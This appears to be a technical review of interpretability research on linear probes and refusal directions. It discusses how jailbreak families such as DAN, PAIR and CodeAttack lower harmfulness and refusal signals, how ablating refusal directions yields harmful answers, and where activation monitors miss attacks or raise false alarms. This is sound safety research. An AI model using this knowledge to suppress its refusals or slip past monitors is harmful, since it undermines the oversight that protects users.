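δ also depends on how the answers are worded. With the stricter templates, the researchers compared scores for a full answer line with scores for the bare answer word. The two sets of scores had correlations above 0.99, but in the changed-prompt condition they favoured different answers at 11% of the prefixes tested.

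### Testing a direction in a new setting

None of this prevents δ from serving as a test case for linear probes, since it is a definite number for every prefix. The researchers trained probes to predict it by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. The probes read the last token's activation at layer 21 of 36. The table gives correlations between predicted and actual δ on responses held out from training:

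| Tested on | Trained on the same condition | Trained on all three | Trained without this condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.770 |
| Changed prompt | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.444 |
| Changed answer words | 0.929 | 0.936 | 0.728 |

Probes that read several layers at once showed a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.378 when trained without the changed prompt. The pooled training did not include the changed task.

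*When Does a Language Model Commit?* argues that if one fixed linear coordinate carried δ, a probe trained without one condition would still work on that condition. The probes did much worse on the omitted conditions, so the paper concludes that the model holds the same information across conditions but in different coordinates.

However, a probe trained on all three conditions has one set of weights, so it gives a single direction for all three. Its correlations are at most 0.003 below those of the separate probes. Shifts and changes of scale do not affect correlation, so this does not show that the same threshold works in every condition. But the probe also identified the favoured answer at about 99% of prefixes where δ was at least 5 or at most −5. A common direction therefore exists for these three conditions. The failed transfer shows only that a probe trained on some of them may not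 find it.

For example, suppose one entry of the activation, c, equals δ in every setting. Another entry, e, always equals 1.5c in two settings, but in a third it varies independently of c with the same spread as before. Training on the first two settings cannot distinguish c from e. Ridge regression penalises large weights, so it gives about 0.31c + 0.46e. This correlates perfectly with δ in the first two settings, but its correlation in the third is only 0.41. Adding the third setting to the training data moves the weight to c, which works in all three settings.

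Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) criticise the same inference in lie-detection research in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish true from false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes worked across all five kinds of statement but were barely better than guessing at detecting when the model changed its answer to agree with the user. Their AUC on that task was about 0.55, meaning that a randomly chosen lie scored higher than a randomly chosen honest answer about 55% of the time. A single linear probe trained on every type of data worked well on all of them.

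Ying and colleagues also found that the angle between two directions is a poor predictor of transfer. Most of the variation in their activations lay in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, and two probes can point in different directions yet give similar outputs on such data. The correlation between two probes' outputs on the test data predicted transfer much better than cosine similarity did (R² = 0.98 against 0.56). So the cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues found between refusal directions do not show how well one direction would work in place of another.

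### A direction for the settings seen so far

A pooled probe can succeed even if the settings have nothing in common for it to read. Suppose each of three settings carries δ in a different entry, and that entry is zero in the other two settings. The sum of the three entries then equals δ in every one of these settings. A fourth setting might carry δ in a fourth entry, which the sum would leave out. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general truth direction may be such a combination of more specific directions.

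Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. It reversed when the prompt announced an "opposite day", so they added opposite-day prompts to the training data. The new direction fitted both settings, but after a long conversation about the model's consciousness, it reversed on questions about that subject while still working on general science questions.

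That is evidence against relying on the direction in new conversations, but the researchers did not train a probe on data that included those conversations. The model's accuracy on the consciousness questions also fell, from 86% to 36%, so a direction that failed to track truth might still have predicted the model's answers.

How far a direction transfers may depend on what changes between settings. In *Rift* (2026), a deception probe trained on one of geography, science and history transferred perfectly to the other two, but the prompt template stayed the same throughout. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, transfer was worst when the template changed and the question stayed the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a direction with an AUC of 0.931 on one benchmark and below 0.5 on another. That direction does not transfer, but a different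 one might work on both benchmarks.

### What would show that no common direction exists

To show that a set of conditions has no common direction, a researcher has to search for one directly. They would train one linear probe on plenty of data from every condition and choose the weights that do best in the worst condition. If that probe still did much worse on held-out responses than separate linear probes for each condition, however much data it received, no single direction would work as well as the separate ones.

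Claims for and against a common direction must both be tested on held-out data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) points out that a probe with 8,192 inputs will fit 100 training examples perfectly whether or not there is any real signal. A good fit to the training data therefore does not show that a common direction exists.

It would be stronger evidence if moving the activation by the same vector v raised q, the probability of a harmful ending, in one condition and lowered it in another. A linear coordinate changes by the same amount, w·v, in both conditions, so it could not rise with q in both. The gradient criterion is harder to apply here because activations barely vary along most of their dimensions, and the gradient of a fitted function is unreliable along those dimensions.

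Conditions can also share a direction but need different thresholds. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUC on later versions of the same models, although the direction associated with safety had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another, so turning the projection into a probability requires knowing which dataset a prompt resembles.

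### Steering along the direction that predicts the answer

A direction that predicts δ may have little influence on the answer. In a pilot experiment, *When Does a Language Model Commit?* steered the last token's activation along directions found by ridge regression and recalculated δ. At the greatest strength, using layer 24, δ moved the intended way at 68% of prefixes, but by only 0.115 on average. Before steering, δ's average distance from zero was about 2.58, more than twenty times the average shift. The favoured answer switched at 1.6% of prefixes, and no final answers changed in a small generation test.

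The effect was still growing at the greatest strength tested, so stronger steering might have done more. The outputs of some individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, predicted δ very well, but steering the best predictors had no more effect than steering randomly chosen heads.

### Adding higher-order terms to a probe

If a linear probe does poorly even after training on every setting, the next step is to allow nonlinear combinations of the activation's entries. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) does this with polynomials. Its probes classify prompts as harmful or harmless, using the average activation over all the prompt's tokens. Harmfulness is a different target from q, because a model may refuse a harmful prompt every time.

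A linear probe computes w₀ + w·z from the average activation z. A second-order term adds a weight for every product of two entries, a third-order term adds one for every product of three, and so on. With 5,376 entries, the second-order term alone would have about 29 million weights. Oldfield and colleagues reduce the number by building the term of order k from 64 linear coordinates, each raised to the power k:

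λ₁(u₁·z)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂·z)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄·z)ᵏ

Each order has its own directions u and weights λ. The researchers train the linear part first, freeze it, then add and train one order at a time up to the fifth. The probe therefore works no matter which order the calculation stops at.

That makes a cascade possible. The linear part gives a first estimate of the probability that the prompt is harmful. If the estimate is close enough to 0 or 1, the cascade stops. Otherwise it adds the second-order term and checks the estimate again. For example, with cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8, it stops at an estimate of 0.05 but goes on to the next term at 0.6. On Gemma 3 27B, the cascade often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt on average than the linear probe. But if the linear part confidently misjudges a disguised harmful request, scoring it at 0.02, the cascade stops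 before adding the terms that might have raised the estimate.

Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on WildGuardMix, a dataset with about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to evade safeguards. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags:

| Model | Linear probe | Neural network probe | Polynomial probe |
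|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B (base) | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial gains between 0.04 and 1.35 points over the linear probe. This fits the small improvement that Kortukov and colleagues got from nonlinear probes when predicting endings. These gains are averages, and the gains on some kinds of harm are larger. At another layer of Gemma, the full polynomial was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear probe on requests for private information about individuals and on social stereotypes.

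### Several routes, curvature or more parameters

The gain could mean that harmful prompts fall into several groups that need different directions. It could also come from curvature within one group, or from the more flexible polynomial probe fitting peculiarities of the dataset. For Gemma, the polynomial probe has about 1.38 million parameters and the linear probe has 5,377.

Oldfield and colleagues gave the neural network probes about as many parameters as the polynomials. The two kinds of probe scored similarly, which suggests that the polynomial form matters little but does not explain why both usually beat the linear probe. Some of the gain seems specific to the training data. For Qwen3, the polynomial beat the linear probe by 1.85 points on held-out prompts from the training set but by only 0.04 on the separate test set.

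But the extra parameters captured more than noise, because the polynomial probe for Gemma did better than the linear probe on a different dataset, ToxicChat. It caught 82.2% of toxic prompts, compared with 78.7% for the linear probe, and wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 12.5%. Moving the threshold on the linear probe's score could not have improved both figures at once.

Reducing each higher-order term from 64 coordinates to one removed most of the polynomial's advantage over the linear probe. If the probability depended on one coordinate and only the shape of the link function was wrong, the smaller polynomial should still have helped, because powers of that coordinate could change the link's shape. The result therefore suggests that several coordinates are needed, although the smaller polynomial may also have been harder to train. It does not distinguish a curved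 route from several straight ones, since both can need several coordinates.

The polynomial's weights do not reveal the groups either. When a prompt asked how to build a nuclear bomb, the probe's score up to the second order was 18.11, and the largest contribution from any pair of entries was about 0.005.

A better experiment would estimate q from rollouts and use prompts with known routes. Researchers could write many requests for the phishing email with the staff-training disguise, many with odd suffixes, and many with both at varying strengths. Prompts that use only one attack could hide the need for a second direction. Researchers would first need to check that the disguise and the suffix produce recognisably different activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) has a suitable set of probes, since it separately varies whether the features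 are linear and whether a layer has one probe or several.

If each route is straight but the two point in different directions, a linear probe should do as well as a nonlinear one within each route. On the combined data, a single linear probe should do worse than a nonlinear one, and combining the outputs of two linear probes, one for each route, with a simple formula should make up most of the difference. If the routes bend, the nonlinear probe should do better even when trained and tested on only one route. Before comparing the probes, the researchers should fit a flexible curve to each linear score, so that an unusual link function is not mistaken for a missing coordinate.

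Researchers could check for the effect of extra parameters by dividing the same prompts into two random groups and training a linear probe on each. If this helped as much as dividing them by route, the routes would not explain the gain. Testing on prompts from a new source would show how much of the advantage depends on the original dataset. *Telling FIBS* (2026) suggests another control by separating a probe's number of parameters from the range of activations it reads. A linear probe that reads several layers has more parameters but still computes a single weighted sum. If it matched the nonlinear probe that reads one layer, the original linear probe may have done worse because it lacked information from other layers, not because it was linear.

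## Harmfulness and refusal as separate coordinates

To test whether a harmful ending depends on several coordinates, researchers need coordinates that differ between routes. The best-studied pair is harmfulness and refusal. The first tends to be high when a request is harmful, and the second when the model is about to refuse. An attack could lower either one.

### Two directions from two token positions

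Chat software wraps each request in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark where the request ends and the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues read activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template that follows it. The model has processed the whole request by both points, but the template affects whether it refuses. When the researchers removed the template tokens after the request, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 96% to 59% for Llama 3 8B, from 100% to 85% for Llama 2 7B, and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2 7B.

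Both directions are the usual differences between group averages. The harmfulness direction runs from harmless to harmful requests and is measured at the last token of the request. The refusal direction runs from accepted to refused requests and is measured at the last token of the template.

Both calculations use much the same prompts, because the model mostly refused the harmful requests and accepted the harmless ones. These prompts alone cannot show which direction corresponds to harm and which to refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore examined harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle options" in financial trading. At the last token of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests were on average closer to those for other harmful requests, and the activations for refused harmless requests were closer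 to those for other harmless ones. At the last token of the template, the activations grouped by refusal instead, although in Llama 2 they did so only in the later layers.

The harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either to the activations made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, at rates of up to 94% for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect.

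Zhao and colleagues separated the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions by asking the model, after each request, whether the request could cause harm. They told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

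This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects. But "Certainly" and a harmful ending are different outcomes, each with its own probability. On ordinary requests, both directions push the model towards refusing, so one weighted sum of the two coordinates might still predict whether it refuses.

Any relation between these coordinates and q, the probability of a harmful ending, may hold for only one version of a model. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score for those requests hardly changed. The researchers report similar results for the refusal representation.

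### Where successful attacks lie

*HARC* uses the same two token positions to compare successful prompts from three families of attack, known as DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack. The directions come from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B they are most alike around layer 12 and separate in the later layers. At layer 27, the groups lie as follows:

| Prompts | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
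| Plain harmful requests | High | High |
| DAN | High | Low |
| PAIR | Below harmless prompts | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low |
| Harmless requests | Low | Low |

The pattern is less clear in Qwen 2.5 7B, where DAN and PAIR prompts have moderate to high values on both coordinates, while CodeAttack prompts again overlap with harmless ones. The separation between the two directions before the reply also varied across five model families.

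*HARC* computes new directions for the response from the average activation over its first 32 tokens. The harmfulness direction now runs from harmless replies to harmful ones, and the refusal direction from harmful replies to refusals. In both models, replies to successful DAN and PAIR attacks lie with other harmful replies, high on both coordinates. CodeAttack replies have lower values but remain distinct from harmless text. So the harmfulness signal that PAIR suppresses in the prompt returns when the model writes the harmful reply. The plots show each group at the token where its signal peaks, which makes the signals look stronger than they are at a typical token.

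The refusal coordinate is high in these replies even though the model is complying, so a value that is high compared with harmless text doesn't necessarily mean that a refusal is likely. Refusals score even higher on average, at least in the data used to compute the direction, because the direction was constructed that way. The two reply directions are closer to being one coordinate in Qwen, where their cosine similarity was 0.69 at layer 27, than in Llama, where it was 0.27.

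The positions of the three attacks do not settle whether q needs two coordinates. Let a be how far an attack lowers the harmfulness coordinate and b how far it lowers the refusal coordinate. Both are 0 for a plain harmful request, and a value of 1 brings the coordinate down to the level of a harmless request. The two formulas used earlier for the disguise and the suffix then give these values of q:

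| Harmful request | a | b | q if only a + b matters | q if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| DAN | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PAIR | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CodeAttack | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both lowered part of the way | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

The values of a and b are rounded from the pattern in Llama, and the last row is invented. A formula with one linear coordinate fits the first four rows as well as a formula that needs two. Only prompts like those in the last row would distinguish the two formulas, and none of the three attack groups falls in that row.

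Another comparison suggests that even two coordinates are too few. Successful CodeAttack prompts lie close to harmless prompts on both axes, but they led to harmful endings and the harmless prompts presumably did not. If the positions really coincide, something outside the two coordinates must account for the difference. The evidence is limited, because *HARC* selected these prompts for having succeeded, and one harmful ending shows only that a prompt's q is above zero.

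The training method in *HARC* teaches a model to raise both coordinates together on harmful requests. In Llama, the average score over four kinds of attack fell from 0.430 to 0.092, but the CodeAttack score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. The paper's explanation is that CodeAttack prompts have almost no signal on either coordinate for the training to amplify. The scores are judges' grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, not shares of harmful responses.

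Most of the improvement comes from training on examples of refusals and penalising changes to the model's behaviour on harmless requests, rather than from linking the coordinates. In a comparison on three kinds of attack, those two parts alone reduced the average score from 0.492 to 0.233, and linking the coordinates reduced it further to 0.120.

### Evidence for more directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of comparing averages. They looked for a direction that makes the model refuse harmless requests when added, and that makes it answer harmful requests when ablated while barely changing its answers to harmless ones.

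They then searched for whole cones of such directions. A cone of N dimensions contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which b₁ to b_N are perpendicular to one another and the weights λ are zero or positive, but not all zero. Every direction in the cone should control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The worst of these directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened faster in smaller models.

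Different directions also seemed to work on different requests. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers tried a few directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each request. This produced more harmful answers than sampling the same number of responses with a single direction. With many attempts, random sampling mattered more than the choice of direction.

Joad and colleagues computed eleven refusal directions, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. These fall into two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Zhao and colleagues compared refusal directions only for different kinds of harm, and found them much more alike. In Qwen2, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with those for other kinds of harm. The corresponding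 average for harmfulness directions was 0.6.

Some of the variety among refusal directions therefore comes from including refusals that have little to do with harm. For example, an incomplete question rarely leads to a harmful ending whether or not the model refuses it, so a direction that governs such refusals may help little in predicting q.

### Evidence for fewer directions

Joad and colleagues tested steering on 200 prompts chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of those it should refuse and half of those it should answer. At the strength they report for Gemma 2 9B, steering along any of the eleven directions raised the refusal rate to between 92% and 100% on prompts the model should refuse, and to between 93% and 100% on prompts it should answer. They describe this as a single trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals.

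Results so close to the ceiling leave little room for the directions to differ. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and found the same overall trade-off, though refusals rose more gradually for the categories unrelated to safety. The one clear exception at the reported strengths was in Qwen 7B, where steering along the direction for incomplete questions left the two rates almost unchanged, at 50% and 47%.

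Their ablation results are stronger evidence for a common direction. On prompts from all the categories, ablating any one of the eleven directions removed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, while ablating one direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories removed 81%. For Llama 3 8B, the best of the eleven removed 39% and the mixed direction removed 70%. As with the probes for yes-or-no answers, a direction that works across settings can exist without appearing in data from any one of them.

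Different types of attack also change a model's activations in partly similar ways. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) computed a vector for each of several types by averaging the changes it caused in the activations. The vectors for different types mostly had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. They then subtracted each vector while the model processed attacks that had previously succeeded, mostly of other types. On average, between 0% and 14% of the attacks still worked, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector of the same length.

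Ball and colleagues also measured harmfulness. Effective attacks lowered it in most of their four models, but the size of the reduction was not clearly related to how often an attack succeeded. That counts against using the harmfulness coordinate alone to predict q.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, call refusal across languages "effectively one-dimensional". They translated harmful requests and their harmless counterparts into 17 languages besides English, then fitted five perpendicular directions to the activations of three models. They scored each direction by its margin, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along it. The first direction's margin was 9.7 in English and 5.3 in the other languages for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 2.8 and 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B. Outside English, the other four directions had margins near or below zero. Even the first had almost no margin in languages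 with little training data, such as Yoruba and Zulu.

This result is about separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. Ifebi and colleagues did not steer the models along the five directions or use them to predict which requests the models would refuse. If the margin is a difference between average projections, geometry explains part of the result. When a direction points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one in some language, every perpendicular direction has a margin of exactly zero in that language. The finding would then be that the direction from harmless to harmful is roughly the same in many languages. A direction with no margin can still affect q, as in the earlier example where two routes lie on opposite sides of one coordinate.

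Their other measurements show that information about harm is not enough to produce a refusal. Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the harmful requests in Swahili, yet linear probes could distinguish harmful from harmless requests in Swahili and similarly resourced languages with an AUC of at least 0.85.

### Directions that move the ending and coordinates that predict it

Much of this evidence comes from changing activations and observing the response. The number of directions that can change q may be much larger than the number of coordinates needed to predict it.

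Suppose q = g(w·h), where h is the activation and g is an increasing function. Adding a vector v to h changes w·h by w·v, so q rises whenever w·v is positive. In the formula where only a + b matters, the directions that raise a, b or both all raise q. They form a two-dimensional cone, yet a + b alone still predicts q exactly.

A five-dimensional cone can exist even though q depends on only one coordinate. Five perpendicular directions can all make the same angle with w, each with a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45. Steering along any of them, or any combination with positive weights, raises q. Steering along one of the five takes about 2.2 times the strength needed along w to raise q by the same amount.

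Ablation is harder to reconcile with a single coordinate. If the activation has no component along the parts of these five directions that are perpendicular to w, ablating one direction removes only a fifth of w·h. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for cones in which ablation works along every direction, so either g would have to be steep enough for that loss to change the outcome, or later layers would have to amplify it. A single coordinate would, however, explain why the worst directions became less effective in larger cones, since ablating one of N such directions removes only 1/N of w·h.

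A shared component could also explain the results of Joad and colleagues. Suppose each refusal direction is a mixture of w and a part specific to its category, and the category-specific parts are perpendicular to w and to one another. If two refusal directions each have a cosine similarity of c with w, their similarity to each other is c². A typical similarity of 0.5 between two refusal directions then means each has a similarity of about 0.71 with w. Steering along either would have 71% of the effect on w·h that steering along w has. This explanation does not work for pairs with a similarity near zero unless at least one of the directions contains very little of w.

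Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of two perpendicular directions changed how strongly later layers expressed the other. They therefore proposed a stricter test, which counts two directions as representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that control refusal and meet this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together produced more harmful answers, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the usual difference between averages. The researchers concluded that the directions belong to distinct mechanisms.

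That conclusion is compatible with a single predictive coordinate, because the criterion covers only how directions affect each other's presence in the activations, not how they combine to produce an outcome. For example, two parts of a network could compute separate refusal signals, u and v, without influencing each other, and a later layer could add them.

The effect of ablating them together doesn't reveal how they combine either. Suppose both signals are 0.6, ablation sets a signal to zero, and each formula from the earlier table now gives the probability of refusal:

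| Signals left | Refusal if only u + v matters | Refusal if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.999 | 0.93 |
| One | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Neither | 0.007 | 0.01 |

Refusals become rarer with each ablation in both columns. The first formula needs one linear coordinate and the second needs two.

The opposite inference also fails. If either attack is enough, adding 1 to a raises q to at least 0.99 whatever b is. One direction can then force a harmful ending, but predicting the ending in ordinary use still requires both coordinates.

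### What the studies measured

None of these six studies appears to have estimated q by sampling rollouts from states with the same value of one coordinate, which would directly test whether that coordinate is enough. In their main evaluations, Wollschläger and colleagues, Ifebi and colleagues, and Ball and colleagues had the model take its most likely token at every step, which gives one response per prompt. Zhao and colleagues and Joad and colleagues report refusal rates averaged over sets of prompts, which do not show how much the probability of refusal varies between prompts.

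Matching prompts on the refusal coordinate would test only whether that coordinate is enough. To test whether any single linear coordinate is enough, researchers would first need prompts that lower harmfulness and refusal by varying amounts. They would use these prompts to find the coordinate that best predicts q, then match new prompts on that coordinate.

If that coordinate were a + b, researchers could compare a prompt at (0.6, 0) with one at (0.3, 0.3), and 100 rollouts from each would be enough to tell the two formulas apart. Finding prompts at those positions would be harder, and adding vectors to the activations instead could create states that no prompt produces.

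## What each summary gives a monitor

A monitor reads one or more numbers while a model works and triggers an action when they look dangerous. The probability of a harmful ending, q, may be enough, depending on which actions are available and how accurately anyone can estimate it.

### When the probability alone is enough

Suppose stopping a response costs C, whether or not it would have ended harmfully, and a harmful ending costs L. Letting the response run costs qL on average, so stopping pays when

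q > C/L

With C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 0.05 whether the request for the phishing email is disguised or has an odd suffix, so the operator does not need to know the route. If harm by one route causes a greater loss than harm by another, the operator multiplies each route's probability by its loss and adds up the results. The sum is still one number, but it is no longer a fixed multiple of q.

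This rule assumes that the monitor decides only once, but most monitors can check again after the next token. For the earlier prefix, q is 0.1, and the next token raises it to 0.82 with probability 0.1 and otherwise lowers it to 0.02. Stopping now gives a loss of 1, and never stopping gives an average loss of 2. Waiting for one token and then stopping only if q has risen gives an average loss of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. Waiting is therefore best, even though q is twice the threshold.

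If q instead stayed at 0.1 until the last token, when it would be too late to stop, the monitor should stop the response immediately. The right decision depends on how soon q will change, which its current value does not show, even if there is only one route. Waiting is also riskier when users see each token as the model writes it, because nobody can take back text a user has read.

### When the route changes the response

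Suppose the operator also has two milder options. Resubmitting the request without its cover story blocks the disguise route, and deleting the odd suffix blocks the suffix route. With the route-resolved probabilities written as (disguise, suffix), the states (0.55, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.55) both have q = 0.6. If blocking one route leaves the other unchanged, removing the cover story lowers q to 0.05 in the first state but only to 0.55 in the second.

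The value of knowing the route depends on the losses involved. With C = 1 and L = 20, even the right fix leaves an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1, so stopping the response is just as good. Stopping might instead carry a loss of 5, perhaps because it interrupts a long and mostly useful task. If applying a fix adds no loss of its own, the expected loss is then 1 with the right fix and 11 with the wrong one. An operator who knows only that q = 0.6 and that the two states are equally common would lose 6 on average by picking a fix at random, so stopping is better. Knowing the route would reduce the expected loss per case from 5 to 1. Applying both fixes at once would make the route irrelevant again, provided that combining them adds little loss.

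To choose between actions, an operator needs the probability of a harmful outcome after each one. That takes at most one number per available action (including doing nothing), however many routes lead to the behaviour.

### Separate alarms and their false positives

With several coordinates, an operator can set a separate alarm for each route. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a similar arrangement, in which several classifiers run at once, each built to detect a specific type of harm. These classifiers are language models rather than probes, and they distinguish types of harm rather than routes to the same harm.

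Separate readings make errors easier to diagnose, because engineers can see which alarm causes most of the false positives and retrain it. Separate readings can also reveal unusual combinations. For example, *HARC* found low harmfulness in the prompt and high harmfulness in the reply for PAIR attacks.

Using several alarms can produce more false alarms. If five independent alarms each go off for 1% of harmless responses, at least one goes off for about 4.9% of them (1 − 0.99⁵). If they all go off for the same responses, the total stays at 1%. Keeping the total at 1% with five independent alarms requires limiting each to about 0.2%, so each will miss more harmful responses.

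These extra false alarms come from estimation errors, not from the existence of several routes. With exact probabilities, q is above 0.05 whenever the probability of any one route is, so separate alarms would never add a false alarm to those from q, but they would miss some cases that q catches. For example, five routes with probabilities of 0.04 each give q = 0.2, four times the threshold, but none of the five alarms would go off. It is therefore better to use the sum of the route probabilities to decide whether to act, and then use the separate probabilities to choose the action.

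Checking repeatedly has a similar effect. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if a monitor has ten independent chances to raise an alarm on each harmless task, each with a 5% false positive rate, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger one. An exact committor would not have this problem, because its expected change is always zero. If q starts at 0.001, it can reach 0.05 in at most 2% of responses, however often the monitor checks.

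Gao tested activation monitors with thresholds set in advance to limit false alarms to 5% or 10%. Monitors that combined activations with information from the text had an AUC of 0.957 for recognising high-stakes requests and 0.935 for predicting refusals. At the 5% setting, they caught only 64% of the high-stakes requests and 72% of the refusals. In a test of agents that had read planted instructions, one activation monitor had an AUC of 0.922 for individual attempts but caught none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt. AUC measures ranking across all thresholds, but a monitor uses only one. A few harmless cases with very high scores can push a strict threshold above most of the harmful cases.

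In the same test, two other monitors had false alarm rates of about 19% and 20%, although their thresholds were meant to allow 10%. Gao counted ten attempts at a task as one case, which is a harsher test than monitoring a single attempt. There were 38 unsafe cases, just short of the planned minimum of 40.

A strict threshold also takes more data to set. Gao's formula requires at least 59 independent harmless cases for 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is no higher than 5%. It requires 299 for 1% and about 1,500 for 0.2%. Dividing a 1% allowance equally among five alarms leaves 0.2% for each, so it takes about five times as many harmless cases as a single alarm at 1%.

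### Routes missing from the training data

A learned estimate of q may be too low on a route that was missing from its training data. Kramár and colleagues tested how well probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash work on unfamiliar prompts. These probes predict whether a request is harmful and don't estimate q, but they can also be wrong on inputs unlike their training data.

Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and multi-turn conversations only. The tests added requests buried in up to a million tokens of code, known jailbreaks, and requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The probes differ mainly in how they combine information from different tokens:

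- The basic linear probe averages its score over all tokens.
- A second version of the linear probe keeps the highest value of a moving average that favours recent tokens.
- The attention probe applies a small neural network and learns how much weight to give each token.
- The rolling attention probe does this within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 designs. The table gives error rates in percent:

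| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Attention | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Rolling attention | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| AlphaEvolve design | 1.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 27.6 |
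| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

Both linear probes are trained in the same way, yet the one that averages over all tokens misses 99% of long attacks, while the one that keeps the highest moving average misses 2%. A linear direction can evidently detect these requests, but averaging dilutes the signal among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. A missed route therefore doesn't prove that the probe needs another direction. However, keeping the highest moving average raised false alarms on harmless multi-turn conversations about security from 8% to 75%.

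Adding the missing long prompts to the training data also works. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much. No classifier was best on every test. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

Each probe's threshold minimises a weighted sum of error rates, in which flagging ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as missing an attack. With C = 1 and L = 20, that weighting would be right if about one request in 190 were an attack and every missed attack caused the full loss. If attacks were more common, a lower threshold would be better.

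### Following the score through the reasoning

A monitor can use a score's history as well as its latest value. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, trained probes on seven reasoning models to predict, from the prompt and the reasoning, whether the final answer would be harmful. They calculated the probe's score at every token and called the resulting curve a probe trajectory. A second classifier then made its own prediction from features of the curve, such as its average, trend, volatility and final value.

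Probes that read only the latest token did poorly, with an average AUC of 0.72. Their scores changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. A committor could not keep changing this much, because the expected sum of its squared changes over a whole response is at most 0.25, and four changes of 0.26 would exceed that. Pooling, which here meant keeping the highest value so far of each feature the probe computes, gave much steadier scores and an average AUC of 0.925.

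The trajectory classifier helped most when the pooled probe had failed to generalise, and added little where the probe already worked well. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the probe's AUC was below 0.70, using the trajectory raised the AUC by 0.217 on average. If the latest score were an exact q, earlier scores could not improve the forecast. Since they did, the latest score must leave out relevant information, some of which can be recovered from earlier scores.

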